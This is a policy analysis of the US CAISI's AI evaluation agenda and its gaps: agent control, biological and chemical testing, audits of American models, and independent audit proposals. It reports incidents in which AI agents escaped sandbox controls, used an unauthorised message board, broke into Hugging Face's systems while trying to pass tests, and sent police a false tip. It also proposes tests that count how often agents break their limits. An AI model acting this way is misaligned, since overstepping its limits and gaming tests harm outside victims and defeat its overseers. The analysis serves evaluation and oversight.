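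Common methods could also help with discrepancies such as the unexplained change in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. Measurement laboratories often handle such discrepancies by testing the same sample at several laboratories and comparing the results. Institutes could similarly run the same open-weight model on the same benchmark, each in its own set-up, and publish the spread of scores. Readers would then know how large a difference between two institutes' scores has to be before they can attribute it to the models.

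Classified tests are harder to check because outsiders can't see the questions. Researchers could write an unclassified test of related skills, run perhaps 30 models on both tests, and publish how closely the rankings agree. If the rankings agree well, the open test could substitute for the classified one, at least until developers began training for it. DualChem, the set of chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, might serve as the open test. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST. This non-profit builds software that lets one party run calculations on another's data without seeing it, which could help when both the test and the model are confidential.

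CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a different kind of partner because it needs to decide what to buy. Smith (2026) reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that the agreement supports USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and compare AI tools. CAISI is to provide ways of measuring security, reliability and performance on an agency's own work, along with guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. An agency that processes benefit claims needs to know how often a model makes mistakes on such claims, which hacking and mathematics tests don't measure. Researchers could help by building tests from real office work and checking whether the scores predict how well a tool performs after six months of use.

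Outside researchers can offer a private dataset to AITE or submit a measurement method to NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online collection in which inclusion doesn't imply endorsement. According to ExecutiveGov, members of the NIST consortium's task group on agents also commented on the October guidance about control incidents. The table shows where contributions would be most useful.

| Task | Method needed | State of the method | Who works on it outside government |
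| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare US and Chinese models | Scores at several budgets; statistics that separate questions from repeated runs | Draft benchmark guide and a statistical report; no agreed rule on budgets or elicitation | Epoch AI, METR, Princeton University |
| Keep tests valid | Held-out tests; reliable review of agents' logs | CAISI uses AI reviewers; AITE has no security tests yet | ARC Prize Foundation; the developers of SWE-Bench and CVE-Bench |
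| Secure agents | Adaptive attacks on whole systems, including access controls | Ten identity principles; no standard test of a complete agent | Gray Swan, MITRE |
| Estimate the risk of real attacks | Threat models, measured human baselines, uplift studies | Draft misuse guide; no uplift study in CAISI's reports on Chinese models | RAND, SecureBio |
| Test with secret material | Open tests that predict classified results; software that protects both sides' data | No public method for checking classified results | Scale AI, OpenMined |
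| Help agencies choose AI tools | Tests built from agencies' own work, with follow-up after deployment | Agreement signed in March 2026; guidelines and tools planned | Princeton University, on reliability |

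## Which risks and questions does the agenda leave out?

CAISI's published evaluations miss several subjects, and better benchmarks and statistics for its existing tests would not fill those gaps. None of its six reports on Chinese models includes a test of whether an agent stays within the limits its operator has set. CAISI has also published very little on biological and chemical weapons. It has published no evaluation devoted to an American model since it was renamed, and no model evaluation that covers harms such as fraud and discrimination.

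### Agents that exceed their instructions

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covers only capabilities, security and safeguards. Its hijacking tests measure how often an attacker can take over an agent, not what the agent does when nobody is attacking it. The Action Plan's research programme on interpretability and control may cover that behaviour, but DARPA leads the programme.

American developers had many incidents of this kind in 2026. In July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) used an unauthorised message board. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems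 while looking for ways to pass their test, although no person had told them to.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half reached an outside party, and the victims included the Australian government's Medicare portal. The writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the real number above 80, though Mitiga has a commercial interest in a high count. All four developers are American. Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents or disclosed fewer, and CAISI's reports don't help to determine which.

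CAISI has responded with advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparing for an incident to notifying the government and the public. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The TechRadar writer objects that none of the outside victims was training or evaluating such agents when an agent reached it.

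The best reason to leave deception out of the published tests is that a deceptive model can pass them. That reason doesn't apply to actions a model takes without being told to, because these usually leave traces in logs.

OpenAI's account suggests how testers could provoke agents into leaving the permitted area. Its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A tester could give an agent some impossible tasks and count how often it leaves the permitted area.

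CAISI already runs Chinese agents on its own servers and has searched agents' logs for cheating, so a basic test of whether agents leave their permitted area would cost little. Three of the agent benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report total 815 tasks. If GLM-5.2 attempted each task once and never left its permitted area, the 95% interval for its true breakout rate would extend up to about 0.37%. At that rate, about four of 1,200 agents would break out. Even a few can matter a great deal, because at OpenAI one agent left a request for help and others found it. A realistic test would therefore have to run many agents at once on shared systems, which would cost more.

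The question is more pressing for open-weight models. OpenAI discovered the intrusion after a security alert on 19 July and then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Nobody can quarantine weights that the public has downloaded, and a small company running them may have no monitoring. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. If their lag in cyber capabilities stays at four to seven months, as UK AISI estimates, they would do so between November 2026 and February 2027.

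### Biological and chemical weapons

Lutnick named both biological and chemical risks in the mandate. For Chinese models, however, CAISI has published only how readily and in how much detail they answer dangerous questions. The GLM-5.2 report includes such a test for biology but not for chemistry. The science benchmarks include questions on both subjects, but they measure academic knowledge.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, fills part of the gap. Its questions are realistic requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security subject to start with. Models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when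 the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. FedScoop didn't name the models, so it is unclear how Chinese models performed.

It is hard to tell from a score of 67% how dangerous a model is. If a task has ten steps and the user needs correct advice on each, a model that is right 67% of the time, independently at each step, would get all ten right in about 2% of attempts. A model that is right 90% of the time would do so in about 35%. But a trained chemist would notice some of the errors, so the same model could be much more useful to a chemist than to a novice.

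Uplift studies measure this directly, and CAISI has begun to write guidance on them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The draft suggests that CAISI takes the question seriously, but the method won't produce results that the public can use for some time.

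Secrecy is easier to justify for this gap than for any other, because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to trust and where it makes mistakes. CAISI could still publish a single conclusion, such as whether a model helps novices more than an internet search does, without releasing the questions or answers. A DNA supplier could use that conclusion to decide how strictly to screen orders.

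### American models

Every report in CAISI's 2025 and 2026 series is about a Chinese model, and American models appear only for comparison. In the Kimi K3 study, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, as TechInformed noted, so the results for those models don't reflect the versions customers use.

In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the office published the results of joint tests with its British partner on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies kept working with the institute afterwards. That is some evidence against the main argument for confidentiality, that developers will share less if they expect the results to be published. Two reports are a small sample, though, and models in 2024 had fewer dangerous capabilities to report.

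Another argument is that developers and their chosen evaluators already publish enough. The Hugging Face investigation is a good test of that, because OpenAI let outsiders in and allowed them to publish. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

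OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, but its own account also covers events outside that period. An agent left the first entry on the message board on 12 May, eight weeks before the period began, and agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters on 19 July, six days after it ended. The independent evidence is strongest for only one week of these events. More generally, AP points out that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and go without their evaluations.

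CAISI also depends on permission, but it doesn't rely on the companies for money or future contracts. It could publish a short account of each American model after release, once the developer has fixed any weaknesses.

### Harms outside national security

Carvao described the old institute's outlook as one of public accountability. Very little in CAISI's published evaluations now concerns members of the public who are not targets of an attack. AP reported that an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The TechRadar writer says the agent was running on one of Anthropic's models and the tip went undetected for 72 days. The potential victims were the police and anyone they might have suspected, and a score for hacking or weapons knowledge would not have predicted the incident.

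Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book flights. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would miss one that did so but also sent the customer's passport details to the wrong company. Finding such a leak requires reading every step the agent took, which CAISI already does when it looks for cheating.

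A test for discrimination could also be fairly easy to run. An evaluator could give a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Even without pairing, about 3,500 applications per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between invitation rates of 30% and 27%, at the usual 5% significance level. A model can process 7,000 applications in an afternoon. Effects on users, such as whether months of conversation with a chatbot leave people more isolated, are much harder to study because they require human participants and time.

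Defenders of the agenda usually argue that other agencies already enforce the laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection. That is a good reason for CAISI not to police these harms, though NIST still has reason to measure them, because enforcement agencies need a reliable way to show that a system discriminates. NIST does some of this work outside CAISI, for example in its ARIA field tests. But the White House wants NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its risk framework, which makes new work on discrimination less likely.

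NIST's plans for AI incidents are more promising. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering guidance on malfunctions and unintended actions. That guidance could cover a false police tip. For now, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, AITE grades models only in selected areas, and none of its first tests concerns these harms.

Other governments have started work on some of the risks and questions the agenda leaves out. The international network of testing bodies ran a joint exercise on AI agents, in which Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain on cybersecurity. The United States was not among the nine participants.

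### Modified models and models from elsewhere

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Removing them would probably change little on the exploit-development tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused. But it did refuse some biological questions, so a modified copy might reveal much more than the public result suggests.

OpenAI measured the effect of such changes on its own gpt-oss model by training it to be as capable as possible in biology. CAISI would need more computing power to do the same with the largest Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because it was difficult to host.

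CAISI has also published nothing devoted to Alibaba's Qwen, although Qwen is the most downloaded Chinese model family and the basis for over 100,000 derivative models. CAISI seems to choose models mainly for their capability, which makes sense for estimating how far Chinese models lag behind. But Lutnick also asked it to track adoption and look for vulnerabilities, and a flaw in a small Qwen model could affect more companies than the same flaw in Kimi K3.

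The agenda also leaves out models from countries other than the US and China. This is easier to defend, because few of them are near the frontier and CAISI's mandate directs its security assessments at adversaries. The developer's nationality matters for backdoors or propaganda, but not to a criminal choosing a model. CAISI has also published little on American open-weight models, beyond using gpt-oss as a comparison in 2025, even though an attacker can download and modify Nvidia's Nemotron as easily as GLM-5.2.

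### Is CAISI too small to do more?

Defenders of the narrow agenda can argue that an office with $10 million a year from Congress should do only what nobody else can. That principle supports biological and chemical testing, because private evaluators can't hold secret weapons data. It also supports testing unreleased American models, at least where developers trust the government with more than they would show a private firm. But it doesn't support everything CAISI publishes now, because private groups already compare models on public mathematics and coding tests. CAISI could give up some of that work to make room for control tests.

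CAISI may also be doing some of the missing work in private. ExecutiveGov reports that the October guidance draws on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, has a long record in alignment research, so someone there has probably looked at uninstructed behaviour. Private tests can help the government and the developer, but they don't help a hospital decide whether to let an agent into its systems, and outsiders can't check them for errors.

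The British institute, UK AISI, publishes more on both subjects. When agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, it published an incident report that included the steps it was taking in response. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published details of safeguard weaknesses that UK AISI found. The incident report covers a single test that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. UK AISI's much larger budget may explain much of the difference.

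### Who could fill the gaps?

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, it says they would need to:

- run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

The most thorough investigations would also train models without particular parts of the data to see what changes. Retraining a frontier model is very expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models, which may not behave the same way. METR also suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts quickly. The main weakness is that developers would have to show outsiders their most valuable secrets, and they can currently refuse.

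The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses a different problem, the influence that developers have over evaluators they choose. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the federal government to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers that opt in would pay fees to fund the system.

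Neutral assignment would make lenient audits less likely. If two of ten accredited auditors are lenient, a developer that chooses its own auditor can always pick one of them, but with random assignment it would get one only a fifth of the time. Auditors would also have less reason to be lenient, because pleasing a developer would not win them its next audit.

If an audit takes ten specialists three months, and each specialist costs $400,000 a year, the audit would cost $1 million. Ten audits a year would cost $10 million, as much as Congress gives CAISI. Fees would need to cover this, but a developer that expects a bad result could choose not to opt in. The remaining members would then each pay more, and some of them might leave too. The draft Great American AI Act avoids that problem by requiring frontier developers to use a licensed auditor.

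Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should rely on private auditors under government oversight. This is a reasonable response, but the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would itself be a federal body, and officials who can pressure CAISI could also pressure the clearinghouse. An administration could also relax the accreditation standards without interfering in any individual audit.

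An auditor with six days and a date range set by the developer would have the same difficulties as METR, even if it were assigned neutrally. Accreditation would therefore have to include minimum rules on what auditors may see, perhaps based on METR's list.

The clearinghouse would also do little about Chinese models, since Z.ai and Moonshot AI have no obvious reason to pay for an American audit. Someone would have to download the models' weights and test them without the developers' help, as CAISI does now. Adding impossible tasks to those tests and publishing how often the agents break their limits would not require a new law or a developer's permission.
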